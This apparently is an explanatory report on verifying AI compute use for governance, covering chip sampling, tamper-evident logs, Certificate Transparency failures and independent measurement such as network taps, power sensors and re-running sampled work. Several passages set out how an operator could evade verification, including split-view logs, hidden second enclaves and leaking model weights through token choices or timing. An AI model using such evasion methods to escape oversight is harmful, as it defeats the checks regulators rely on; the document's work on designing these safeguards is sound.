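On 30 November Nvidia went further and announced that it would require the software at all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that customers will use the service to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. xAI had about that many in one cluster in 2024. Nvidia also promised to continue its physical checks at customers'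 sites. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse.

Nvidia's existing physical checks are also hard for outsiders to evaluate. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for suspected diversion, denies wrongdoing. A complete count could be good evidence only if Nvidia tested the chips and Megaspeed could not prepare for the visit.

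The Chip Security Act may make some form of location check a legal requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which still had to pass. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among inspections, statements by companies and signal-based checks, so it would not necessarily make delay measurement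 compulsory.

### Sampling chips to enforce training rules

These checks are meant to determine whether a chip is genuine and where it is. The idea of sampling chips to enforce training rules largely comes from Shavit's 2023 proposal, which used random sampling to find out whether a chip had taken part in a forbidden training run.

Under the proposal, each chip's firmware would occasionally copy the part of the AI model held in the chip's memory and keep a short digital fingerprint of it. It would do this at random times so that the operator could not swap in a harmless model beforehand. Inspectors would later select chips at random and examine them on site or at a neutral location. They would confirm each serial number, read the stored fingerprints and look for physical tampering. The operator would have to supply a matching record of the training run for every fingerprint, and the verifier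 would test that record by repeating parts of the run.

The sampling formula has the same form as the one for fakes. Here f is the share of the operator's chips that took part in the run, and t is the chance that a participating chip stored a fingerprint from it. For an operator with 100,000 H100s, Shavit considers a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the EU threshold, completed in 30 days:

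- The run needs at least 3,820 chips working at their full peak rate, so f is 3.8 per cent.
- If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average, t is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 30), or 95 per cent.
- For a 90 per cent chance of detection, the verifier has to inspect about 63 chips every 30 days. Shavit's table gives 771 a year.

This estimate is conservative because it assumes full utilization. At 40 per cent utilization, the run would occupy 2.5 times as many chips, and about 25 inspections a month would be enough. Smaller runs are much harder to detect. Shavit estimates that a run the size of GPT-3, at 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, would require 24,300 inspections a year, or nearly a quarter of the fleet.

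Shavit's 90 per cent guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the chosen size. A fingerprint made early in a run is not incriminating, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the limit. A verifier who wants to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP therefore has to set the formula for half that amount.

An operator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If it uses 382 chips for 300 days instead of 3,820 for 30, each inspection is a tenth as likely to pick a participating chip, but the verifier makes ten times as many inspections before the run ends, so the chance of detection stays at about 90 per cent. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, since the total number of fingerprints is the same. This is an advantage over the compute balance, where spreading a run over a year makes it much harder to detect.

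If several owners each contributed a few chips to a shared run, f would be small for each of them. Shavit would address this by treating all owners as a single owner. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

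The proposal depends on features that were missing or unproven when Shavit wrote. Many chips already sold lacked the necessary security hardware. Firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. If an operator with 100,000 chips exempted a tenth of them, the exempt chips could reach the EU threshold in about 29 days at 40 per cent utilization, and inspectors would not sample them.

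Later work has kept parts of the design. Baker and colleagues include chips that record traces of their own activity as one of six layers of verification. They think this layer could eventually give the clearest view of how chips are used, but see unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, including suppliers the verifier cannot trust. Their other layers include devices outside the chip, which could work with older hardware, and interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. They expect that determined states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

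The 2026 export proposals use random selection without the fingerprints, so they can establish that a chip is present but not what it has computed. Nvidia's daily attestation provides another part of Shavit's design, evidence that a chip is running approved firmware. It covers every enrolled chip that supports it, not just a sample, but Nvidia's description of the service doesn't mention any record of the models a chip has trained. An operator could pass all of these checks while using genuine, correctly located chips for an undeclared run.

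## Logs that reveal alteration

An operator can run an undeclared job on genuine, correctly located chips, so a verifier also needs usage records. The operator's administrators can edit those records, but cryptographers have developed logs in which later edits leave evidence. Each design counters an attack that defeated a simpler one.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes whether the input is one job record or a year of them. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who keeps those 32 bytes can therefore tell later whether the file has changed.

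To avoid storing a separate hash for every record, the auditor can use a hash chain, in which each hash also covers the one before it:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, Xᵢ is the new record, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The latest hash depends on every record so far and on their order. If somebody edits record 6 in a chain of eight, the stored values of C₆, C₇ and C₈ no longer match the records.

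This exposes an intruder who can change the records but not the hashes. Someone who can change both can edit record 6 and recalculate the three hashes almost instantly, and a reader who never saw the old chain can't detect the edit. To catch that person, the auditor needs either an old hash that the person can't alter or a secret that the person doesn't have.

### Keys that a later intruder cannot recover

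A message authentication code is a short tag calculated from a record and a secret key. Nobody can make a valid tag without the key. But the computer that writes the log has to hold the key, so an intruder who takes over the computer can forge tags for old records.

Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, which first circulated in 1998, address this with keys that change over time. In a forward-secure system, stealing today's key does not allow the thief to forge yesterday's tags. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describe a logging system that works this way:

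1. The logging computer and a trusted computer elsewhere share a secret starting key.
2. For each new record, the logging computer extends the hash chain and uses the current key to tag the latest hash.
3. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and permanently erases the old key.

Suppose an intruder takes over after record 1,000. They get the key for record 1,001 and can calculate all later keys, but they cannot reverse the hash to recover earlier ones. The trusted computer still has the starting key, so it can recreate every key and would detect a forged tag on record 900.

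Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder controls the computer, it will log whatever the intruder wants. They also note that cryptography cannot prevent records from being deleted and can reveal the deletion only if the logging computer eventually contacts the trusted one. Preventing deletion requires a physical medium, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

*A New Approach to Secure Logging*, by Ma and Tsudik, describes another weakness, called truncation, in which an intruder deletes the end of the log. The intruder has good reason to do this, since the entries made just before the break-in may show how it happened. The remaining entries still have valid tags, and the trusted computer may have no record of how many to expect. The paper proposes combining all the tags into a single running tag and erasing the separate ones. An intruder who finds the running tag for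 1,000 entries cannot work out what it was after 950, so cutting the log back to 950 entries would leave it without a valid tag.

All these designs depend on the logging computer working as intended until somebody breaks in. An operator that plans to deceive a regulator can copy the starting key on the first day, recreate every later key and rewrite any record. Erasing keys therefore helps an employer investigate a dishonest technician, but it is much less useful to a regulator who suspects the employer.

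### Merkle trees

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) instead assumes that the log's operator may be dishonest from the start. Outside auditors check the operator by repeatedly demanding proofs. To keep these proofs short, the paper uses a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of individual records in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers every record.

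Nobody would want to calculate SHA-256 by hand, but a toy version can show how the tree works. Take eight jobs, and let each record contain only the job's size in units of 100,000 accelerator-hours:

12, 35, 8, 21, 60, 72, 19, 40

In a simplified hash tree, each record is a number, and its hash is the last two digits of seven times that number. The combined hash of two hashes is the last two digits of the sum of three times the left one and seven times the right one. A real tree has the same structure but uses longer hashes, because two-digit hashes would be trivial to forge.

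Job 6 is the 7.2-million-hour training run from the earlier examples, which exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilization. If an administrator changed its record from 72 to 54, the run would appear to have used 0.78 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilization, which is below the threshold.

| Level of the tree | Original hashes | Hashes after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eight jobs | 84, 45, 56, 47, 20, 04, 33, 80 | 84, 45, 56, 47, 20, **78**, 33, 80 |
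| Four pairs | 67, 97, 88, 59 | 67, 97, **06**, 59 |
| Two halves | 80, 77 | 80, **31** |
| Root | 79 | **57** |

Four of the 15 hashes change, including the root. An auditor who had written down only the original root, 79, would know that the log had changed.

The auditor can also check one job without seeing the others. This is called an inclusion proof. For job 6, the operator supplies the record, 72, and three hashes from elsewhere in the tree: 20 for job 5, 59 for jobs 7 and 8, and 80 for jobs 1 to 4. The auditor then works upwards:

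- The record 72 gives 04.
- 20 and 04 give 88.
- 88 and 59 give 77.
- 80 and 77 give 79, which matches the root.

If the operator supplied 54 instead of 72, the result would be 57. With a real hash function, the operator could not find substitute hashes that produced the original root.

Each extra hash in a Merkle proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A tree of eight (2³) records needs a proof of three hashes, and a tree of about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) records needs 30, which take up 960 bytes at 32 bytes each. With a hash chain of the same length, an auditor checking a random record would need about half a billion hashes on average, or 17 gigabytes.

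Crosby and Wallach tested their prototype on 80 million events. Its proofs were about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a chain. This difference matters because an operator that logged the state of each of 100,000 accelerators every ten minutes would create a billion records in less than 75 days. The operator would need to add about 167 events a second, and the prototype could add 1,750 a second using one processor core.

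A consistency proof shows that an operator has only added to the log since the last audit. Suppose the auditor recorded a root of 80 when the log contained four jobs, and the operator now presents a root of 79 for eight jobs. The operator sends the hash for jobs 5 to 8, which is 77. Since 80 and 77 combine to give 79, the first four records cannot have changed. With a real hash function, an operator that had altered job 3 since the audit would have no valid hash to send.

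Crosby and Wallach also allow each hash to cover a summary of the records below it, such as the largest value. In the example, the largest of jobs 1 to 4 is 35. A regulator that asked for every job above 5 million accelerator-hours could skip that half of the tree, receive jobs 5 and 6, and have proof that the log contained no other job that large. This would suit rules based on compute thresholds, because the operator would not have to reveal its smaller jobs. It would not detect a large run that a customer had split into several small jobs.

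### What an administrator with the whole log can still do

A Merkle tree offers no protection if only the operator has seen its root. An administrator who holds all eight records can change job 6, recalculate four hashes and claim that the root was always 57. Crosby and Wallach therefore do not consider a log tamper-evident if the operator knows a particular root will never be audited.

The operator therefore has to sign each root and send it to outsiders on a fixed schedule. Crosby and Wallach mention printing it in a newspaper. A root reveals very little about the jobs, so publishing it need not expose commercial secrets. The operator should still add a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise somebody who saw the hash could guess the record's contents by hashing every plausible value.

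The operator can still rewrite anything it has recorded since it last published a root. Publishing hourly limits this window to an hour, whereas an operator that published annually could wait to see whether a training run had crossed a threshold and then alter the year's records before anyone else had a root to compare them with.

Auditors do not have to check every root, provided that the operator cannot predict which ones they will choose. If they check a random tenth of the roots, the operator has a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection if it tampers with one root, but less than a 5 per cent chance if it tampers with 29.

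Publication alone does not stop an operator from keeping two logs and showing one to a regulator in Brussels and the other to a regulator in Washington, a deception called a split view. Both logs can pass every inclusion and consistency proof, so the regulators can detect it only by comparing roots, either directly or through witnesses, outside parties that countersign the roots. Transparency.dev, a site for developers of such logs, explains that witnesses check that a log only grows and, by coordinating with one another, help ensure that everyone sees the same version. Before signing a new root, a witness requires proof that the new root extends the last one it signed, so an honest witness can sign roots for only one version.

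Suppose there are n witnesses and readers accept a root only if k of them have signed it. To support two conflicting versions, the operator needs 2k signatures. Each honest witness will provide one, and each dishonest witness can provide two. Therefore:

dishonest witnesses needed = 2k − n

If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to create a split view. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but readers will then reject honest roots whenever two witnesses are offline. These counts hold only if the witnesses are independent, which would be doubtful if the operator chose and paid them.

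Public witness services are still fairly new. *Certificate Transparency*, a 2026 page from IPng, a network company that runs logs and witnesses, lists one witness for testing, one for staging, and a production witness that is still under construction.

An operator can also try to cut off the end of the log. Once a regulator holds a root for eight jobs, the operator cannot claim there were only six, but it might stop sending roots and say nothing has happened since. Consecutive sequence numbers help expose missing records. The regulator can also require the operator to log a heartbeat, a short entry made at fixed intervals even when no job starts or finishes. With one every ten minutes, a 30-day log should contain 4,320 heartbeats, so a log with only 4,176 is missing a day's worth.

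Ma and Tsudik point out that recording events at a fixed rate is awkward for systems whose events are irregular. Writing a small heartbeat entry at regular intervals, alongside the ordinary entries, avoids most of that difficulty. But the heartbeat shows only that the logging software was running, and either a power cut or a dishonest administrator could interrupt it.

### Certificate Transparency

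These techniques already protect a very large public record of website certificates. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a certificate stating that the site's cryptographic key belongs to that site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a wrongly issued one could help an impostor pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency requires authorities to put certificates in public logs, where anyone can look for mistakes. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that browsers are eventually meant to refuse unlogged certificates, which would effectively force authorities to log every certificate they issue.

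When an authority submits a certificate, the log's server returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. The log operator periodically signs and publishes a new root. Independent monitors download the entries, calculate the root themselves and compare it with the published one. Website owners can search the entries for certificates they never requested.

*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how recalculating a log's root exposed an error in the Yeti 2022 log. On 30 June 2021, Ayer's monitor calculated a root from the log's first 65,569,149 entries that did not match the published root. The problem was in entry 65,562,066. The log's operator said that one bit had changed before the operator signed the root. Ayer confirmed this by flipping each bit of the entry's correct hash in turn until the result matched a hash in the tree.

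A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably caused the change, but the operator could not repair it. Making the entry fit the published root would have required finding a certificate that produced the incorrect hash, which is not practical. The operator made the log read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. Web users noticed nothing because browsers already required receipts from several logs for each certificate.

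The failure is strong evidence that outside monitors can detect even a tiny change in a huge log. It also means an honest AI operator could ruin its log by accident. A verifier would need a procedure for closing a broken log and opening another without letting the operator rewrite the old records.

Most known failures have had mundane causes. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counts 23 between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 ended the log's useful life. In six cases the log never included certificates for which it had issued receipts. In four, the operator published inconsistent roots, the same evidence that a split view would produce:

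- In 2016 an operator used the same signing key for a real log and a test log.
- In 2017 an operator mishandled a database recovery.
- In 2020 an operator connected a test log to live data, which damaged two logs.

Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security compromise and none to an operator deliberately rewriting its log, though the causes of four are uncertain. A verifier who receives conflicting roots from an AI operator should therefore investigate before accusing it, and check whether the mistake favoured the operator, just as they would with a faulty utilization formula.

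Late entries are easier to detect because the rules set a deadline. Ayer (2025) reported in *TrustAsia CT2025A and CT2025B MMD Violations* that one log had still not added an entry nearly 44 hours after accepting it. In a January 2026 discussion, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, the log designer Filippo Valsorda wrote that a log that fails to publish a fresh root within the permitted delay breaks the rules as much as one that is offline. AI operators could be held to the same standard.

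A warning is useful only if somebody responds to it. In March 2025, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, ran short of database capacity, and its Nessie 2025 log failed to include certificates that it had accepted. In *DigiCert working to address log issues*, a discussion begun by Blevins (2025), the company said that staff received alerts about slow responses from 20 March but took no action on Nessie until 31 March. It blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

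Nessie failed at about 880 million entries. DigiCert warned at the time that its Yeti 2025 log, which had reached 1.25 billion entries, might fail similarly. *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) announced that July that Chrome would retire the log after unrecoverable errors. Keeping a billion-entry log running is therefore much harder than producing a 960-byte proof from it.

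Let's Encrypt (2025), another certificate authority, describes a newer type of log, proposed by Valsorda, that costs less to run and eliminates the delay between issuing a receipt and adding the entry. This removes one common source of failure, but IPng still had to retire one of its new logs in September 2025 because a software bug had put incorrect data into two entries.

An AI developer that logged its own jobs would both write the entries and run the log. In Certificate Transparency, issuing a certificate and running the log are separate roles, and the website's owner knows which certificates are legitimate. Valsorda notes that in newer transparency logs the same organisation often produces the entries and runs the log, which makes strong protection against split views more important. A cloud customer could check the entries for its own jobs, but no outsider would know whether the entry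 for an internal training run was correct.

### Cloud logs and compromised machines

Cloud providers and operating systems already offer some of these protections, but the protections differ in whom they guard against. Amazon Web Services' CloudTrail records actions in a customer's account, such as starting a rented machine. If the customer turns on integrity checking, Amazon hashes the log files and signs an hourly list of the hashes. Each list includes the previous list's signature, so the lists form a chain.

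The integrity check in Amazon's CloudTrail would help a company discover that one of its own employees had edited or deleted a log file. The company still has to trust Amazon, which writes the original entries and holds the signing key, so the check would be poor evidence if a regulator suspected Amazon itself. It also covers only requests to the cloud service, not the calculations a program performs on a rented accelerator.

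Journald, a logging program used on Linux computers, can seal its records with keys that change over time. This mainly protects against an intruder who takes over the computer later, and the owner has to trust that the machine was sound before then. *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (Dörre and Ottenhues, 2023) uses journald as an example of what can go wrong when engineers add cryptography to a complex system. MITRE's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023), an entry in a public list of software flaws, records that an attacker could cut off the end of a sealed log and resume sealing without causing an error in the integrity check. The developers reportedly denied that this was a security vulnerability, but an auditor who relied on the check alone would miss the deletion.

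*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) considers an attack that leaves log entries before the intruder takes control of the operating system. To preserve those entries, the logging system tags each one as soon as it is available and immediately updates its secret. This works only if the intruder cannot read the secret from the system's protected memory before gaining full control. An operator with full control from the start does not face that obstacle.

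*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) considers an attacker with full control of the machine and possibly physical access to it. In its design, a separate hardware module holds the key material and destroys each part after use, while an auditor uses a complete copy in safe storage to check the log. A valid log is therefore also indirect evidence that the module is still in use. For AI compute, the verifier would have to keep the complete copy, and the module would have to prevent the operator from extracting its secrets.

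### When the log is intact but the report is false

Inclusion and consistency proofs establish only that a log's entries have not changed since outsiders first received a root covering them. Even if an operator's log passes every proof, five witnesses have countersigned every root, and no heartbeat is missing, the usage report based on the log could still be false.

An unaltered entry can still be false. If the administrator in the eight-job example had entered 54 from the start, the first published root would have been 57, and every later proof would have matched it.

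A job missing from the log causes the same difficulty, and records can go missing without dishonesty. In an incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the certificate authority Certainly disclosed that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their expected internal audit entries. During capacity tests on 1 and 2 April 2026, it had issued 280 to 360 certificates a second, which overloaded the channel that carried messages to the log. All but one of the affected certificates came from the tests. Certainly discovered the gap during its annual audit, and hashing the log afterwards would not have revealed it.

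Another report on Mozilla Bugzilla describes how Google Trust Services failed to record events in July 2025 after a security token expired. Its engineers responded by making the software write a successful authorisation to the audit log before updating the main database. An AI operator could do the same for jobs by having the scheduler start each one only after the log has accepted its entry.

Certificate Transparency also relies on browsers to check for logging. An authority can issue an unlogged certificate, but browsers that enforce the rules will reject it, so it is of little use. An unlogged training run, however, is just as useful to a developer as a logged one. The scheduler could block unlogged runs, but the operator controls the scheduler and could bypass it. To show that the log is complete, the verifier would need either chips that block unlogged work or measurements from sensors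 outside the operator's control.

Even a true and complete log of accelerator-hours does not rule out the low utilization figures described in the section on usage logs, so the verifier has to repeat the FLOP calculation.

A verified log limits an operator's ability to change its account of a run after seeing the result. If the operator must record each job's purpose, starting model and output before it publishes the next root, it cannot secretly relabel a successful run months later as a discarded experiment, which the EU guidelines would let it leave out of the total. To lie about the run, it would have to enter false information early, before it knew which other records an investigator might obtain.

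## Measuring compute use without relying on the operator

A log that nobody can alter can still contain false entries, because the operator writes them. To check whether an entry was true when it was written, a verifier needs an independent measurement, meaning evidence that the operator cannot alter between the chip and the verifier. For example, an operator decides how much electricity to use, but it cannot edit the reading on the power company's meter.

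The operator can still interfere before the measurement happens. It might run a cable around the meter, or run pointless work on idle chips so that the power reading matches a false declaration. The verifier therefore has to know who built the instrument, whether anything can bypass it, and what other activity would produce the same reading.

| Route | What it measures | What the verifier must trust | Maturity | What could defeat it |
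|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage reports signed by the chip | Operations performed | Manufacturer, firmware and signing key | Proposed; signed identity checks already exist | A stolen key |
| Confidential computing | Which software started in a protected environment | Manufacturer and physical security | On sale | Physical attack; a second environment on the same machine |
| Sealed enclosure with its own processor | Data and instructions entering and leaving the chip | The enclosure's design and supply chain | Proposed | An undetected break-in |
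| Network tap | Traffic on a cable | The tap and the guarded area around it | Ordinary taps are on sale; a version for mutual distrust exists in simulation | Another way in or out |
| Power sensor | Electricity drawn | The sensor and its wiring | Meters are common; identifying jobs is experimental | Different work that draws the same power |
| Sampled re-running | Whether declared inputs give the declared results | The machines that repeat the work | Small demonstrations | Undeclared work; loose tolerances |
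| Hidden-capacity test | Whether a machine has spare memory or is busy | The timer, and a correct figure for total capacity | Early experiments | Fast memory or an identical chip elsewhere |

### Signed reports and confidential computing

The most direct measurement would come from the accelerator itself, which could count its operations and sign the running total together with a fresh random number from the verifier, as in attestation. At 40 per cent utilization, a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second adds about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. If the operator withheld one day's report, the next day's total would still include the missing work. Over 30 days, the combined totals of 10,000 such chips would rise by 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the operator had logged the whole month as maintenance in the scheduler.

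Current chips do not keep a sealed record of this kind, and a total would not show what the work was for. More detailed reports could reveal too much. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that performance counters, which record a processor's low-level activity, can leak secrets from protected programs. A daily total should be much safer than a reading every millisecond, but less useful for telling jobs apart. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, because anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle sign a false total without having the chip.

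Confidential computing, which is already sold commercially, creates a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. As the environment starts, the hardware hashes the software being loaded and signs the result. The verifier checks whether this hash matches that of a program it has approved. Such a program could record every job and block unlisted models. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already build private AI services this way, so Gloria Z expects commercial demand to fund many of the improvements a verifier would need.

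However, the hash may leave out settings that change how the program behaves, and someone may alter the program after it starts. The attestation also covers only one environment. The operator can start a second one on the same machine with different software, and neither has information about the other. If an operator diverted 1 per cent of the capacity of 100,000 accelerators in this way, the diverted compute would reach the EU threshold in about 290 days at 40 per cent utilization.

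Monfared and colleagues cite practical, low-cost attacks on Nvidia's version of confidential computing, which Nvidia does not claim can withstand advanced physical attacks. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer, because the provider uses cameras and locked cages to keep its own staff away from the machines. But an operator suspected of deception owns the cameras and cages, and it can practise attacks on spare chips. An attestation from its machines is good evidence only if the verifier has another reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

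### Sealed enclosures

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposed by Petrie and colleagues are designed to withstand tampering by an owner with physical access, even a government. Inside the sealed enclosure, a guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else, so it can inspect all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip. A second job would have to pass through the same processor, which should close the largest gap in confidential computing. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

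Guarantee processors on many chips could together prove that a training run stayed below a compute limit without revealing exactly how much it used, or enforce the limit by refusing to continue the run. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring regular firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and blocking any chip that misses one. This would keep security fixes up to date, but it would give whoever controls the updates power over the whole fleet. They leave open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of governments.

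This was still a proposal in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be.

### Network taps and power sensors

A verifier can also measure what goes in and out of the building, without touching the chip. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. The simplest optical tap is a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which sends part of the light down a second path and has no electronics to hack. Financial exchanges already use more elaborate taps to keep timestamped records of trading.

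A network tap measures communication, so it cannot count operations directly. Its usefulness depends on which link it monitors. The links between a cluster and the outside world carry prompts, answers and files, which people can interpret fairly easily. A large training run makes the heaviest use of the links between accelerators, which are harder to tap because they carry data at much higher rates. That data consists of arrays of intermediate numbers, which are hard to interpret without other records.

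Power sensors work on the supply wires, outside the host computer's control. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Kimpson tries to check a declared workload from the current that a GPU draws. Gloria Z expects training and inference to have different power patterns but is unsure how much detail those patterns can reveal.

Power sensors on every server would detect hidden work better than a single meter for the building. At 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators draws about 175 megawatts. A building meter with a 2 per cent error could miss 3.5 megawatts, enough for 2,000 chips. At the H100's rate and 40 per cent utilization, those chips would reach the EU threshold in about 145 days. With a sensor on every server, independent errors would partly cancel and a single busy server would stand out. An operator could hide the rise in power use by running harmless work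 on idle chips and later replacing it with a secret job, though it would have to pay for the electricity.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves a cluster

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presents a design for using taps when nobody trusts the operator. The paper calls the operator the prover, because it has to prove its claims. A gateway on every link between the cluster and the outside world hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Each hash is a commitment, because it ties the prover to the data behind it.

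The prover keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and require the prover to put the matching data into a secure facility, where machines repeat the declared work and check that it produces the same traffic. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token of an answer. If one customer receives a 120-token answer and the next receives 70 tokens, the first hash covers the whole of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover has to supply both questions and show that the declared model gives those answers.

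The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. Packet headers contain fields that a sender can fill almost freely, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. If one side chose those numbers, it could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could carry a message.

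Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the prover can recalculate each hash and confirm that no secrets are leaving with it. Secrecy also depends on how many packets each hash covers, because a verifier could guess short contents, as with hashed log records. A language model chooses from only about 200,000 tokens, so if each token were hashed separately in a predictable wrapper, the verifier could identify the token. Cankaya and colleagues say that covering 100 packets with each hash removes this problem.

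For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the prover would store an estimated 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. The prover's disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume a separate hash and a 200-byte wrapper for every token. Hashing tokens in larger groups and packaging them more efficiently could reduce the storage by several orders of magnitude.

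The design is much less mature than its parts. Cankaya and colleagues had only a Python simulation of the gateway, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single 100-gigabit link is roughly 2,600 times faster. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at that speed, so the gap may be mostly an engineering problem. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Holding packets back to hide their timing would add roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay.

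An operator could still leak some data by faking hardware failures and using the point at which each answer breaks off as a signal. With 200,000 GPUs and about 96 failures a day, this would leak around 1,200 bits a day, so smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 17 million years. Small choices in the wording of answers could leak data much faster. If the verifier's re-runs have to tolerate small numerical differences, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At full capacity, the same cluster could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export the model in under three days.

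The gateway also does not prevent a hidden job from running. It makes the results hard to export, but only if someone guards the site against radio transmitters, signals on power lines and unrecorded cables. A developer could train a secret model and leave it inside the cluster. But if the developer used that model to answer outside users, re-running a sample of their requests on the declared model should produce different answers.

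### Re-running a random sample

Re-running a computation checks whether the declared inputs produce the declared results. As with serial numbers in a hardware inspection, the operator must commit to its records before the verifier chooses a sample.

The sampling formula for detecting fake chips also applies to jobs. Cankaya calculates in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that 3,000 re-runs with no discrepancies give 95 per cent confidence that no more than 0.1 per cent of the declared work is false, regardless of the total amount of work. The overview is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Cankaya published it partly to have specialists point out its mistakes.

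An honest re-run may not give exactly the same numbers as the original. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

- (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding.
- 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

Accelerators split each large sum among many small units, and the order of addition, which can slightly change the result, depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip processes together. The verifier could accept results that nearly match, but this tolerance would let a dishonest operator hide small deviations, much as the loss allowance at Luch let Smirnov hide his thefts. The 40-megabit leak comes from such a tolerance.

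Cankaya would instead make the re-run exact. The operator would record the chip model, the exact model weights, how it divided the work among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests in each pass). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment while a model answers requests, so the extra record is small. With this information, a different kind of computer can reproduce the original order of additions. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the software was not built for speed and the test did not involve training.

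The re-run also needs a place where the verifier can check secrets without learning them. Cankaya prefers an isolated room inside the operator's data centre. It would hold at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every set would repeat the work, and a result would leave the room only if they all agreed.

Computers that check an operator's claimed results could use fast commercial accelerators that nobody fully trusts. A small, simple device would give the accelerator the inputs but withhold the operator's answer, then compare the two results itself. A sabotaged accelerator could not copy the operator's answer, so it would have to do the calculation.

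Cryptography may eventually make the room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took an Nvidia A100 accelerator 803 seconds, while the pass itself should take less than half a second. The computing time is manageable if only a sample of requests is proved. One hundred GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, and if all were valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. How to reproduce a chip's rounding exactly inside such a proof is still unsolved.

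### Testing for hidden memory and capacity

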